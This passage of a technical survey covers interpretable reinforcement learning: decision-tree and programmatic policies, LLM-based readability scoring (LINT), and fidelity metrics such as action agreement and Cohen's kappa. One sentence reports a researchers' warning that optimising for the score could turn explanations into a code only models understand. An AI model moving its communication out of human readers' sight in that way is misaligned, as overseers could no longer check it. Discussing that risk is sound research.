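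1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Let the current tree act for 10,000 steps.
3. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, again with the help of a network that the final policy does not need.
4. For each recorded state, calculate new action probabilities that favour the actions with a positive advantage.
5. Fit a new tree to these probabilities with the usual CART method, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
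6. Return to step 2, for 1,500 rounds in all.

Every ten rounds, DTPO copies the tree, makes each leaf in the copy always take its most probable action, and tests the copy. The copy with the best return becomes the final policy. This is still a small conversion, since a leaf that trained with 60% "left" and 40% "right" now always moves left. But the test measures return after the conversion, and the agent runs the same converted tree that a person reads.

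Each round also trains a new tree from scratch, so the tree has to learn the whole policy from that round's batch of experience. Vos and Verwer found that batches of 10,000 steps were enough for most tasks, and they suggest 50,000 for complex ones.

### Growing the tree one question at a time

An older approach adds questions to the tree during training, so nothing has to be converted afterward. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf that holds an estimated value for each action. Each leaf also keeps estimates for several questions that could split it. The algorithm adds the best of these questions if the expected gain in return, weighted by how often the agent visits the leaf, exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while no leaf is split and jumps back up after every split, which gives the new leaves' estimates time to improve before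 those leaves are split again.

Roth and colleagues tested Conservative Q-Improvement with a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An earlier method, which splits a leaf whenever its value estimates seem to come from two different groups of states, produced trees of 194.2 nodes on average and a return of −75.73. Conservative Q-Improvement produced trees of 20.2 nodes and a return of −18.59. When they tuned it for small size instead, the trees had seven nodes and the average return fell to −27.20. One failed run out of ten accounts for almost all of that drop, and the other nine averaged −18.8.

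The result shows how many fewer questions a tree needs when each must be useful enough to justify adding it. However, the test covered only one simple task and included no neural network for comparison, and the algorithm can't undo a bad early question.

### Making each question an action

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* keeps the neural network but restricts what it can observe. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The network receives only a lower and an upper bound for each measurement of the state. It can choose an ordinary action or a query that narrows the bounds but incurs a small penalty. After every ordinary action, the bounds return to their widest values.

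Suppose the agent is on square 10 of the frozen lake. At first, the network's input specifies only that the square's number is between 0 and 15.

1. It asks whether the number is at most 7. The answer is no, which leaves 8 to 15.
2. It asks whether the number is at most 9. The answer is no, which leaves 10 to 15.
3. It asks whether the number is at most 10. The answer is yes, which leaves only 10.
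4. It moves down.

This is one path through a decision tree. To write out the rest, a program gives the trained network the widest bounds, records the question it outputs, and repeats this with the bounds that follow from each possible answer until every branch ends in an action. Because the network's actions depend only on the bounds, the tree reproduces its policy exactly. The penalty on questions favours short trees.

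CUSTARD, the training procedure built on this idea, came close to the best possible return on three small tasks. In one, where the agent has to make items in the right order, its trees had an average depth of about four, compared with about six for VIPER. In another, the agent drives along a road with one slow lane and two faster lanes with potholes. When the depth limit was too low for a tree to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD learned to stay in the slow lane. VIPER copied an expert that changed lanes, but its tree was too shallow to do this properly and drove into potholes.

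The method is hard to train reliably. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested it on seven toy problems in which the agent had to sort 16 points into two groups. A tree of depth two solves each problem perfectly, but neither of the two algorithms they tried found it consistently. They replaced the neural networks with exact calculations, one part at a time, and traced the failures mainly to errors in the networks' estimates. A more basic difficulty is that the network has to choose well without seeing the full state. A reader can predict the agent because the tree is its exact policy, but training may not find a good tree.

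### Searching for the best small tree

If the probability of every outcome in the environment is known, a program can search for the best tree of a given size without training an agent. Most practical reinforcement learning problems don't meet this condition, but when one does, the search shows how much the size limit alone reduces the return. OMDT, the method of *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, treats the search as one large optimisation problem. Two papers from 2025 try to make such searches faster.

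*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) presents dtPaynt, which divides the possible trees into families and discards a family once it can prove that no tree in it beats the best found so far. On a scale where 0 is an agent acting at random and 1 is the best possible policy, dtPaynt found trees that scored 1 on three models with two to 16 times fewer questions than an exact tree version of an optimal policy. For a model in which several processes must agree, a tree 38 times smaller than the exact version scored less than 0.07 below the best possible policy. In a maze, a tree 25 times smaller scored only 0.76.

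Some of dtPaynt's smallest trees are less useful for prediction than their size suggests. If a leaf names an action that isn't available in the current state, the agent picks an available one at random. In a model with a million states, this rule allowed a tree with a single action and no questions to achieve the best possible score, while the exact version had about 393,000 nodes. In states where that action is unavailable, a person using the small tree can predict only that every available action is equally likely.

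In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) alternate between evaluating the current tree and finding the best replacement. They limited the trees to a depth of three, so each had at most eight leaves. SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. It did better than OMDT run for an hour on five of nine models, tied on one and did worse on three. Its largest gain, 1,202% on a model of a communication protocol, was substantial, from 0.05 to 0.64 on a normalised scale. A 506% gain on another model only raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.003, so the tree remained almost worthless. Both papers compare their methods with OMDT, and neither settles which of the two new methods is better.

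Researchers also continue to work on distillation, for example in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. Xiong and colleagues argue that distillation wastes a small tree's capacity, since the tree may use some of its questions to copy decisions that aren't needed for a high reward. The pothole road is a clear example, though it was designed to show this problem.

### Whether readable policies cost performance

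The claim that trees need not perform worse than networks has good support on simple control tasks and small grids. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with networks on both:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain Car | 95 | 94 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 |
| Grid, random start | 0.963 | 0.964 |
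| Grid with a door and key | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| Grid with a wide lava barrier | 0.760 | 0.953 |

Trees suit grid worlds because the useful tests concern single facts, such as whether there is lava ahead. Physical control often depends on a combination of measurements, such as angle and velocity. A tree that tests one measurement at a time has to approximate a slanted boundary in steps, and a small tree has few steps. Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL may not be ideal for tasks that model physical relationships. The lunar lander result is strong evidence that trees perform worse on such tasks, since the distilled and converted trees did even worse than SYMPOL.

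Vos and Verwer's comparison covers 17 tasks, with trees of at most 16 leaves. On four of them, a tree beat both kinds of network they trained, but some of these wins mean little. On cart-pole, DTPO averaged 493.8 and the better network 492.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. Marton and colleagues' network reached 500 on the same task. A tree can also win because the network trained badly.

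The same problem affects the cases where trees lost to networks. On a slippery lake of 64 squares, DTPO's trees had an average return of 0.42, while the best network had 0.84. VIPER's trees, with the same limit of 16 leaves, reached 0.85, so a readable policy could match the network, but direct training failed to find one. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope, DTPO scored a perfect 1.00 and VIPER only 0.27, because VIPER's teacher had learned a poor policy. Someone who needs a readable agent has reason to try both methods before concluding that readability reduces performance.

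The number of leaves needed also varies widely between tasks. Vos and Verwer got close to the best return with four leaves on cart-pole, eight on the 16-square lake and 16 on their version of the pendulum. If the pole starts hanging below the cart, the tree needs at least 64 leaves, and they think even a tree limited to 32 leaves for that task may be too large to interpret in full. They also left out tasks where the agent sees an image, because a reader would learn very little from a question about the brightness of a single pixel.

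## Writing the policy as a program

A programmatic policy is a policy written as a short program, which can contain arithmetic, loops and memory of earlier observations. It can therefore repeat a series of moves until something happens, whereas a decision tree has to choose every action afresh from the measurements it receives. Researchers usually restrict the program to a domain-specific language, a small language with commands for one kind of task.

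### A driving program and its sketch

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their language contains numbers, basic operations such as addition and comparison, a command that reads a sensor's value at an earlier step, and a command that combines several past values, for example by adding them. This allows far too many programs to search, so the engineer also supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the program's general shape and leaves gaps for the search to fill.

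The driving sketch uses PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a quantity near a target. In plain notation, it allows the following:

```
program    = controller
             or: if condition then program else program
controller = a × current error + b × sum of recent errors
             + c × latest change in the error
condition  = a weighted sum of sensor readings is above 0
             (several such tests may be joined by "and" or "or")
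```

The search has to find the numbers, the conditions and how many branches to use. It produced this program for the accelerator:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                      target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             + 0.01 × the same difference, summed over five readings
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
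```

A reader can see at once that only two of the car's 29 sensors affect the accelerator. It is harder to see how often the car uses each branch of the program. Track position ranges from −1 to 1, so the band around the centre line is extremely narrow, and the car presumably spends most of its time on the second branch.

The large number in the last line also makes the output sensitive to small changes in engine speed. If the car is on the centre line and its engine speed has been 0.42 for five readings, the output is about 0.08 and the car accelerates towards its target engine speed of 0.44. If the engine speed has instead just risen from 0.418 to 0.42, the last line contributes −0.098 and the output becomes slightly negative, although the engine speed is still below the target. A reader who predicts that the car will accelerate whenever its engine is too slow will often be wrong.

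### Searching with a neural guide

A small change to a program can alter its reward abruptly, which makes reward a poor guide for the search. Verma and colleagues therefore use a trained network as a guide and look for a program whose actions are close to the network's. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search, works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive.
2. Record the sensor readings and the network's actions over one lap.
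3. List program templates that fit the sketch, shorter ones first, and tune their numbers to imitate the recorded actions.
4. Test the closest imitations on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
5. Drive a lap with the current program and record what the network would have done at each point.
6. Among programs with a similar structure, choose the one with the smallest distance from the network.
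7. Return to step 5 until the reward stops improving.

The distance in step 6 is

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert,$$

where $e_N$ is the network, $e$ is the program and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of recorded sensor histories. Step 5 applies the idea behind DAgger.

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and gave each version twelve hours to find a program that could finish a race:

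| Driver | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without branches | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | none found |
| Program found without step 5 | none found | none found |
| Program found without the sketch | none found | none found |

The sketch was essential, so the method depends on an engineer who already knows roughly what a good policy looks like. On the easier track, the branches made almost no difference.

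The program would predict the network's behavior poorly. It was 45% slower than the network on the harder track, and its steering varied only about a quarter as much. Verma and colleagues avoided this mismatch by letting the program drive instead of the network. They also proved limits on how abruptly the program can accelerate.

### Alternating between a network and a program

A network may learn to drive in a way that no program in the language can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PROPEL, a method that alternates between two steps. The first uses a neural network and gradient methods to improve on the current program's actions. The second searches for a new program that imitates the improved policy. This is a form of mirror descent, since the method takes a step through the space of all policies and then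 projects the result back onto the policies that the language can express.

Each round starts from a program, so the network has less room to drift towards behaviour that programs cannot express. This should make the network easier to imitate, but the final program can still differ from the last network it imitated.

### Learning programs from reward alone

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) presents a method that needs no guide. At each choice in the grammar, such as between a controller and another "if", the method includes both options and gives each a weight. The policy starts as a weighted mixture of all programs up to a size limit. Training alternates between adjusting the numbers inside the programs and adjusting the weights. The method then keeps the option with the largest weight at each choice and trains the resulting program further.

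They tested the programs on simulated robots and measured the final distance from the goal as a share of the starting distance. In a maze for a four-legged robot, their programs ended at 0.10, compared with 0.33 for programs that imitated a network by the 2018 method. On a hurdle course, their programs ended at 0.03, compared with 0.67 for the imitating programs.

Two features of these programs limit what a reader can predict. An "if" blends both of its branches using the sigmoid function from the soft trees, so when the weighted sum in its condition is 1, the robot's action is 73% from the first branch and 27% from the second. The branches also call neural networks that Qiu and Zhu had trained beforehand to walk up, down, left or right. The maze program's first branch is 95% "up" and 5% "left", so a reader can predict the robot's direction but not how it will move its legs. These networks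 were essential, since programs limited to weighted sums of the measurements ended at 0.87 in the maze.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used a language with real loops. Their agent, Karel, moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It has five actions and five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the square ahead is clear. A program for climbing stairs to a marker can be this short:

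```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left
    move
    turn right
    move
```

The LEAPS system finds policy programs in two stages. It first generates 50,000 random programs, without reference to any task, and uses 35,000 of them to train a network that converts a program into a list of numbers and back. The network is trained to give similar lists to programs that behave alike. For a new task, LEAPS converts a batch of lists into programs, runs them, and chooses the next batch from around the lists whose programs did best. The finished program runs without the network.

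| Task | LEAPS | Neural network | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Add markers to marked squares | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Collect markers from four corners | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Clean a house | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best possible return is 1. Compared with the network, LEAPS did worst on collecting a marker from every square, which needs a longer and more complex program than most of the random programs it was trained on. In *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, Lin, Lee and colleagues also note that earlier programmatic policies struggle with long, repetitive tasks.

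Trivedi and colleagues asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve some of the weaker programs. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, and five raised it by 125%. This suggests that the participants understood the programs well enough to find faults. However, they thank only three participants in the paper, and improving a program is a different task from predicting its next action.

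### Turning trees into editable code

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a trained network and distil it. Their system, INTERPRETER, first removes measurements that never change. It then fits a tree by DAgger or by VIPER's weighted version, converts the tree into "if" and "else" statements in the programming language Python, and merges redundant branches. The tree's questions can compare two measurements, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball in Pong. Here is its Pong program with the names simplified:

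```
if paddle_y − ball_y <= −0.59:
    if ball_x <= −0.61:                 up
    elif paddle_y − ball_y <= −0.81:    down
    else:                               stay
elif ball_x <= 0.05:
    if opponent_y <= 0.25:              down
    else:                               up
elif ball_x − ball_y > −0.20 and paddle_y − ball_y > −0.43:

up
else:                                   stay
```

Height is measured downwards from the top of the screen, and the opponent is on the left. In the first two lines, the paddle moves up, away from the ball, if the ball is far on the opponent's side and well below the paddle. Someone who knows only the aim of the game would instead expect the paddle to follow the ball.

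The program also uses the opponent's position, which in normal play is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. As a result, the agent plays badly in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing `opponent_y` with `ball_y` prevented this without any retraining. In Seaquest, a submarine game, adding one rule at the top of the program raised the share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. An edited program no longer describes the network it came from, so predicting that network requires the unedited version.

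Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but did worse in Tennis and on two of the simulated walking robots. On the original Atari version of Pong, VIPER's weighting gave results similar to DAgger's for trees of the same size. This contradicts Bastani and colleagues, who found that VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger on their own version of the game.

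In a survey of 19 machine learning practitioners, INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust among four kinds of Pong policy. Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and nobody had to predict an action, so the ratings show which policies look readable.

### Whether programs carry over to new tasks better than networks

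The 2018 driving programs completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. LEAPS programs that had learned to climb stairs and escape mazes on small grids worked perfectly on 100-by-100 grids. Results like these led researchers to claim that programs generalise better than networks.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparisons and found that the networks had been at a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the driving programs coped with new tracks because the programs drove more slowly, so they trained networks with half the usual reward for speed. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete laps. Of these, 76% could also drive one new track and 69% the other. On the harder track, only four of 15 networks learned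 to complete laps, but all four could also drive both new tracks.

The program carried over to other tracks more reliably than the cautious networks, even though it lapped the easier training track in 1:01 and they took 1:17. Slower driving may therefore not fully explain why the program carried over better.

On Karel's grids, the original network received the whole grid as input, while the programs perceived only the squares around the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view, plus the agent's last action. These are the returns on the large grids:

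| Task | LEAPS program | Network with whole grid | Network with local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Add markers to marked squares | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers from four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The network that saw the whole grid was an especially weak comparison. At least for the stairs and the maze, Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it on the large grids because the size of its input changed. Its scores of zero on those tasks therefore show that it failed to learn on the large grids, not that its earlier behaviour failed to carry over.

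A third test favoured programs slightly. A car had to leave a parking space, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. The programs were state machines, which switch between a few modes such as "forward and left". Two of 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of 15 networks did. On average, the state machines succeeded in 16% of cases and the networks in 18%, so neither was reliable.

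Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs should have a clearer advantage on tasks that need a data structure, such as a list of squares still to explore. They tested this on mazes with few walls. A network with memory scored 0.09 on 20-by-20 mazes and 0.11 on 100-by-100 mazes. A program that used breadth-first search scored 1.00 on both. This textbook method explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. The program's result comes from a single run, and its method assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, so the comparison illustrates the argument more than it fairly tests it.

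A program is easier to predict than a network even when both work equally well. A reader can tell in advance from the stair-climbing loop that the agent will treat the hundredth stair like the first. A network may do the same, but people have to test it to find out.

### Programs that language models write

Rajabpour and colleagues generated the maze program with FunSearch, a system that repeatedly prompts a language model for new code, runs it and builds on the versions that score best. The breadth-first search appeared after 21 rounds. The model wrote ordinary Python, so no engineer had to design a special language.

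In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also show images of the agent's behavior to the model, so that it can identify patterns of failure before it revises the code. On two standard control tasks, their programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

*PolicyEvolve* (2025) applies the approach to games with several players. If a program crashes, the model uses the error message to repair it. The model then keeps revising the program until it wins more than 60% of its matches against a pool of earlier programs, and the program joins the pool. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) and *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) continue this work.

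A policy written in ordinary Python doesn't need a sketch, but it also lacks the limits a sketch puts on a program's form and size. Even short code can mislead, because the model chooses the names. The agent follows the formula used to compute a quantity named `safe_distance`, so a reader who trusts the name without checking the formula may predict the wrong action.

### What it takes to follow a program

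A reader can predict all 80 actions on a staircase of 20 steps from the five-line stair-climbing program. A decision tree with the same perceptions could not express this behaviour, because the right action depends on where the agent is in the cycle.

For the same reason, the reader may need to know both where the agent is and which line the program is on to predict the agent's next action. The loop checks for a marker only at the start of each round, so if the agent crosses the marker's square partway through a round, it walks past the marker and keeps climbing. This isn't explicit in the program, so the reader has to run the loop in their head to notice it.

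State machines make this memory easier to track by giving each mode its own place in a diagram. In the parking example, the car moves forward and left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then backward and right, repeating until it is clear. An observer has to know the current mode to predict the next move, as with the mouse that Azeem and colleagues describe.

Some programs also depend on rules outside the code. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, print a ten-line program for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, trains units and fights. The program loops over all the player's units and gives each one an action. Once a unit has an action, later lines cannot change it, so lines that run earlier have priority. A nested loop puts training workers first.

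Bashir and colleagues compare this program with a version that has the line for training workers in the outer loop. The second version seems to give workers a lower priority, but both play the same way because, at the start of the game, the player cannot yet afford or carry out anything that would compete with training workers. To predict this, a reader has to know the game's prices and requirements as well as the program.

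### Scoring readability with a language model

Tests with human readers are expensive, particularly when the readers need to know both programming and the game. Bashir and colleagues propose a substitute, the LINT score, which measures how much of a program's behaviour survives translation into plain language and back:

1. One language model receives the program and a description of its programming language. It explains the program in ordinary words, without going through it line by line.
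2. Another model checks the explanation for programming jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third model receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and writes five programs from them.
4. A computer compares each new program's behaviour with the original's and keeps the best score.

For a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs, the score is

$$\mathrm{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B\big(\pi,\; L_r(L_e(\pi, G, C), G)\big).$$

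Here $L_e$ writes the explanation, $L_r$ reconstructs the program, $G$ is the programming language and $C$ contains the rules for explanations. $B$ measures how similarly two programs behave, for example by action agreement.

Bashir and colleagues tested whether making programs harder to read lowers the score. They added lines that do not affect behaviour, then added more. All the models were GPT-4.

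| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that a computer wrote | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 that people wrote | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The baseline for these action agreements is 0.733, the agreement between two different programs from the computer-written set. It is this high partly because most actions in the game consist of workers gathering resources. With 23 useless lines, the explanations therefore gave no better agreement than picking another program from the set at random. An agreement of 0.945 is well above the baseline, but the useful range is only about 0.733 to 1.

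The test shows that the score detects clutter, but not that it detects a loop that people find hard to follow or a number whose effect they underestimate. Bashir and colleagues note that a language model may have learned more about a game than the people who will read the program, which would make the score too high, or may not have learned the programming language, which would make it too low. They also warn against training systems to maximise the score, because the explanations could then become a code that only the models can interpret.

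An example from Bashir and colleagues shows another weakness. The explanation describes some units as "idle" guards, but the program makes them attack any enemy within range. The third model restored the attack command correctly, probably because it also had the description of the language. A person who relied on the explanation could expect those units to do nothing. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard, and the score does not replace measuring how accurately people predict with programs or with trees.

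## Measuring agreement one state at a time

In Bashir and colleagues' tests, two different MicroRTS programs chose the same action 73.3% of the time. Action agreement is the most common measure of fidelity, and this baseline suggests that a surrogate can score well on it after copying very little. Some variants correct for this, but all of them depend on which states are tested.

### Action agreement and its variants

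Let $\pi$ be the original policy, $\tilde\pi$ the surrogate and $D$ a set of test states. Action agreement is

$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D} \mathbb{1}\{\tilde\pi(s)=\pi(s)\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

Suppose a network drives a car, and at each step it either brakes or drives on. It brakes in 50 of 1,000 test states. One surrogate never brakes. It matches the network in the other 950 states, so its action agreement is 95%, but it predicts none of the braking. A second surrogate brakes in 40 of the 50 states where the network brakes, and also in 60 states where the network drives on. It matches the network in 930 states, so its action agreement is only 93%.

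Agreement per action is calculated separately for each action, averaging over only the test states where the network chooses that action. The surrogate that never brakes scores 0% for braking and 100% for driving on. The second surrogate scores 80% and 93.7%.

Chance-corrected agreement, which statisticians call Cohen's kappa, averages over all the test states but subtracts the agreement that two unrelated policies would reach:

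$$\kappa = \frac{F-F_c}{1-F_c}, \qquad F_c=\sum_a p_a q_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of test states in which the network chooses action $a$, and $q_a$ is the same share for the surrogate. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. For the surrogate that never brakes, $F_c$ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so $\kappa$ is 0. For the second surrogate, $F_c$ is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and $\kappa$ is 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5.

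Many networks give each action a probability and then choose at random. Comparing one random choice from each policy is misleading, because even two identical policies that brake half the time would agree in only half the states. Dmitruka and Freivalds compare the tree's action with the network's most probable one, which avoids this problem but ignores how often the network does something else. The probability distance, or total variation distance, includes that information. In each state it is

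$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid s)-\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\big|,$$

and the final score is its average over the test states. If the network brakes with probability 0.4 and the surrogate always drives on, their most probable actions match but the distance is 0.4. A reader who predicts "drive on" in that state will be wrong exactly 40% of the time.

For continuous actions, such as a force, two policies almost never choose exactly the same number, so researchers average the squared difference between the two actions over the test states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses this measure for a tree that balances a pole by pushing a cart with a force between −3 and 3. The paper also uses R², which compares the tree's squared error with that of always predicting the network's average action. An R² of 1 means the tree matches the network exactly, and 0 means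 it does no better than always predicting the average. The paper plots the match but gives no value for either measure.

Squared error can be small even when the tree makes the mistake a reader cares about most. If the network pushes right with a force of 0.1 and the tree pushes left with 0.1, the squared error is 0.04. If both push right, with forces of 2.5 and 2.9, it is 0.16. A reader who uses the tree to predict the direction of the push is wrong only in the first case, where the squared error is smaller.

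The remaining variant weights each disagreement by its cost. Bastani and colleagues use the loss

$$\ell(s,\tilde\pi) = V(s)-Q(s,\tilde\pi(s)),$$

which is the return the agent would lose by taking the surrogate's action once and then following the original policy. Suppose that failing to brake costs 100 on average and braking needlessly costs 1. The surrogate that never brakes then loses 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5 per state. The second surrogate misses ten occasions to brake and brakes needlessly 60 times, so it loses 1.06.

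| Measure | Never brakes | Brakes too often |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Agreement where the network brakes | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement where the network drives on | 100% | 93.7% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average probability distance | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average squared error (brake = 1, drive on = 0) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average return lost per state | 5 | 1.06 |

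Like action agreement, probability distance and squared error favour the surrogate that never brakes, because they weight a rare action only by how often it occurs.

It also helps to group the test states by the surrogate's action, because someone using the surrogate knows what it predicts but not what the network will do. The second surrogate predicts braking in 100 states, and the network brakes in only 40 of them. When it predicts driving on, it is right in 890 of 900 states. Its "drive on" predictions are therefore much more reliable than its "brake" predictions, a difference that can't be seen from the overall agreement of 93%.

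### How the choice of test states decides the score

The same two surrogates get different scores on different roads. The surrogate that never brakes has an action agreement of 99% on a motorway where the network brakes in 1% of states, and 80% in a town where the network brakes in 20% of states. If the second surrogate's agreement for each action stays the same, it scores 93.5% on the motorway and 91% in the town, so it ranks below the first surrogate on the motorway and above it in the town.

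Which states to test on depends on what the reader wants to predict. Testing on states the network visits is enough to predict its next action in ordinary use, but forecasting a whole run also requires testing on states the tree visits.

The cost-weighted measure is particularly sensitive to the choice of states. Bastani and colleagues prove that if the loss is averaged over the surrogate's own states and multiplied by the number of steps, the result is exactly how much less return the surrogate earns than the original policy. This does not hold for averages over other states. In their corridor example with 30 steps, the original policy moves left eight times and then takes the side exit. A surrogate that always moves right disagrees in all nine states on that route. But one step to the right loses no reward in any of them, because the agent would still have time to turn back and take the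 exit. On these states, the surrogate's action agreement is 0%, yet its cost-weighted error is zero, the best possible score. On its own route, its total loss is 0.5, the difference between the original policy's reward of 30 and its own reward of 29.5.

Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which a line was heavily loaded, so the 78.3% agreement between their tree and the network may not hold in calm periods. Even in these states, a few actions dominate. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and gives action 147, which reconfigures a single substation. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, the other leaves can contribute at most 10.4 percentage points to the 78.3%. A surrogate that always gave action 147 would then agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time.

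Disagreements can also cluster in particular situations. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports 97.9% agreement for decision trees that copy a team of drones on a grid. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. An operator who wants to predict behaviour in crowds therefore needs a separate agreement score for crowded states.

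Test runs can also start from unusual states. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for starting positions that reveal varied behaviour. Their agent had trained from a single starting position on an 11-by-11 grid, and they stopped its training early so that it would still make mistakes. The search works as follows:

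1. Choose a set of random starting positions and run the agent from each.
2. Score each run by how far its path lies from the paths of the other runs, and by how much it differs from them in the variety of states it visits and in the agent's certainty about its actions.
3. Create new starting positions by combining and slightly changing high-scoring ones.
4. Keep the positions with the best scores and repeat, usually for 40 rounds.

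Altmann and colleagues searched for informative runs of the agent to show people, and did not test a surrogate. The same search could also find states for testing one. On the frozen lake, for example, it might start a run on square 1, where the three-rule tree and the network differ. Agreement on such states would not estimate how often the surrogate is wrong in ordinary use, so it would need to be reported separately.

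The paper also uses "fidelity" differently, for a score that measures how widely the returns of a set of runs spread around their average, with more weight on longer runs. The score doesn't compare actions or involve a readable policy. *ReShap* and the SILVER extension described below both cite the paper when they introduce fidelity, but they calculate action agreement, so their figures are not comparable with those of Altmann and colleagues.

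### Held-out episodes and the uncertainty of a score

A large tree can memorise the actions in its training states and still be wrong about new ones. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) deliberately let their trees overfit and measured fidelity of at least 99% on the training states. They justify this by noting that they had access to the whole state space, which left no new states to test. That is reasonable for a small grid. For continuous states, however, their system uses a selection of important states, and a score on that selection would not measure fidelity on the rest.

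In most tasks, the test therefore needs held-out episodes, meaning complete runs that were not used to build the surrogate. Holding out random states is not enough, because consecutive states in a run are often almost identical. If step 501 is in the training set and step 502 is in the test set, the tree may be tested on nearly the same state it was trained on. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains its agent and trees on two months of data and tests them on 14 other days, although it compares them by reward rather than by agreement.

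The similarity of neighbouring states also affects the uncertainty of the score. Suppose a test has 20 episodes of 500 states each. The surrogate matches the network perfectly in 19 episodes but differs in 400 states of the other one, perhaps because the car skidded early on. Its action agreement is 96%. A calculation that treats the 10,000 states as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 95.6% to 96.4%, which is far too narrow. Resampling by episode gives a more realistic interval:

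1. Draw 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the action agreement on the episodes drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

About 36% of the draws leave out the bad episode and score 100%. About 8% include it at least three times and score 88% or less. The interval therefore runs from 88% to 100%.

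If a test finds no disagreements, every draw scores 100% and resampling gives no useful interval, but the number of states tested still gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate. If the surrogate disagrees with the network in a share $p$ of states, the probability of finding no disagreement in $n$ independent states is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. With zero disagreements in 1,000 independent states, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

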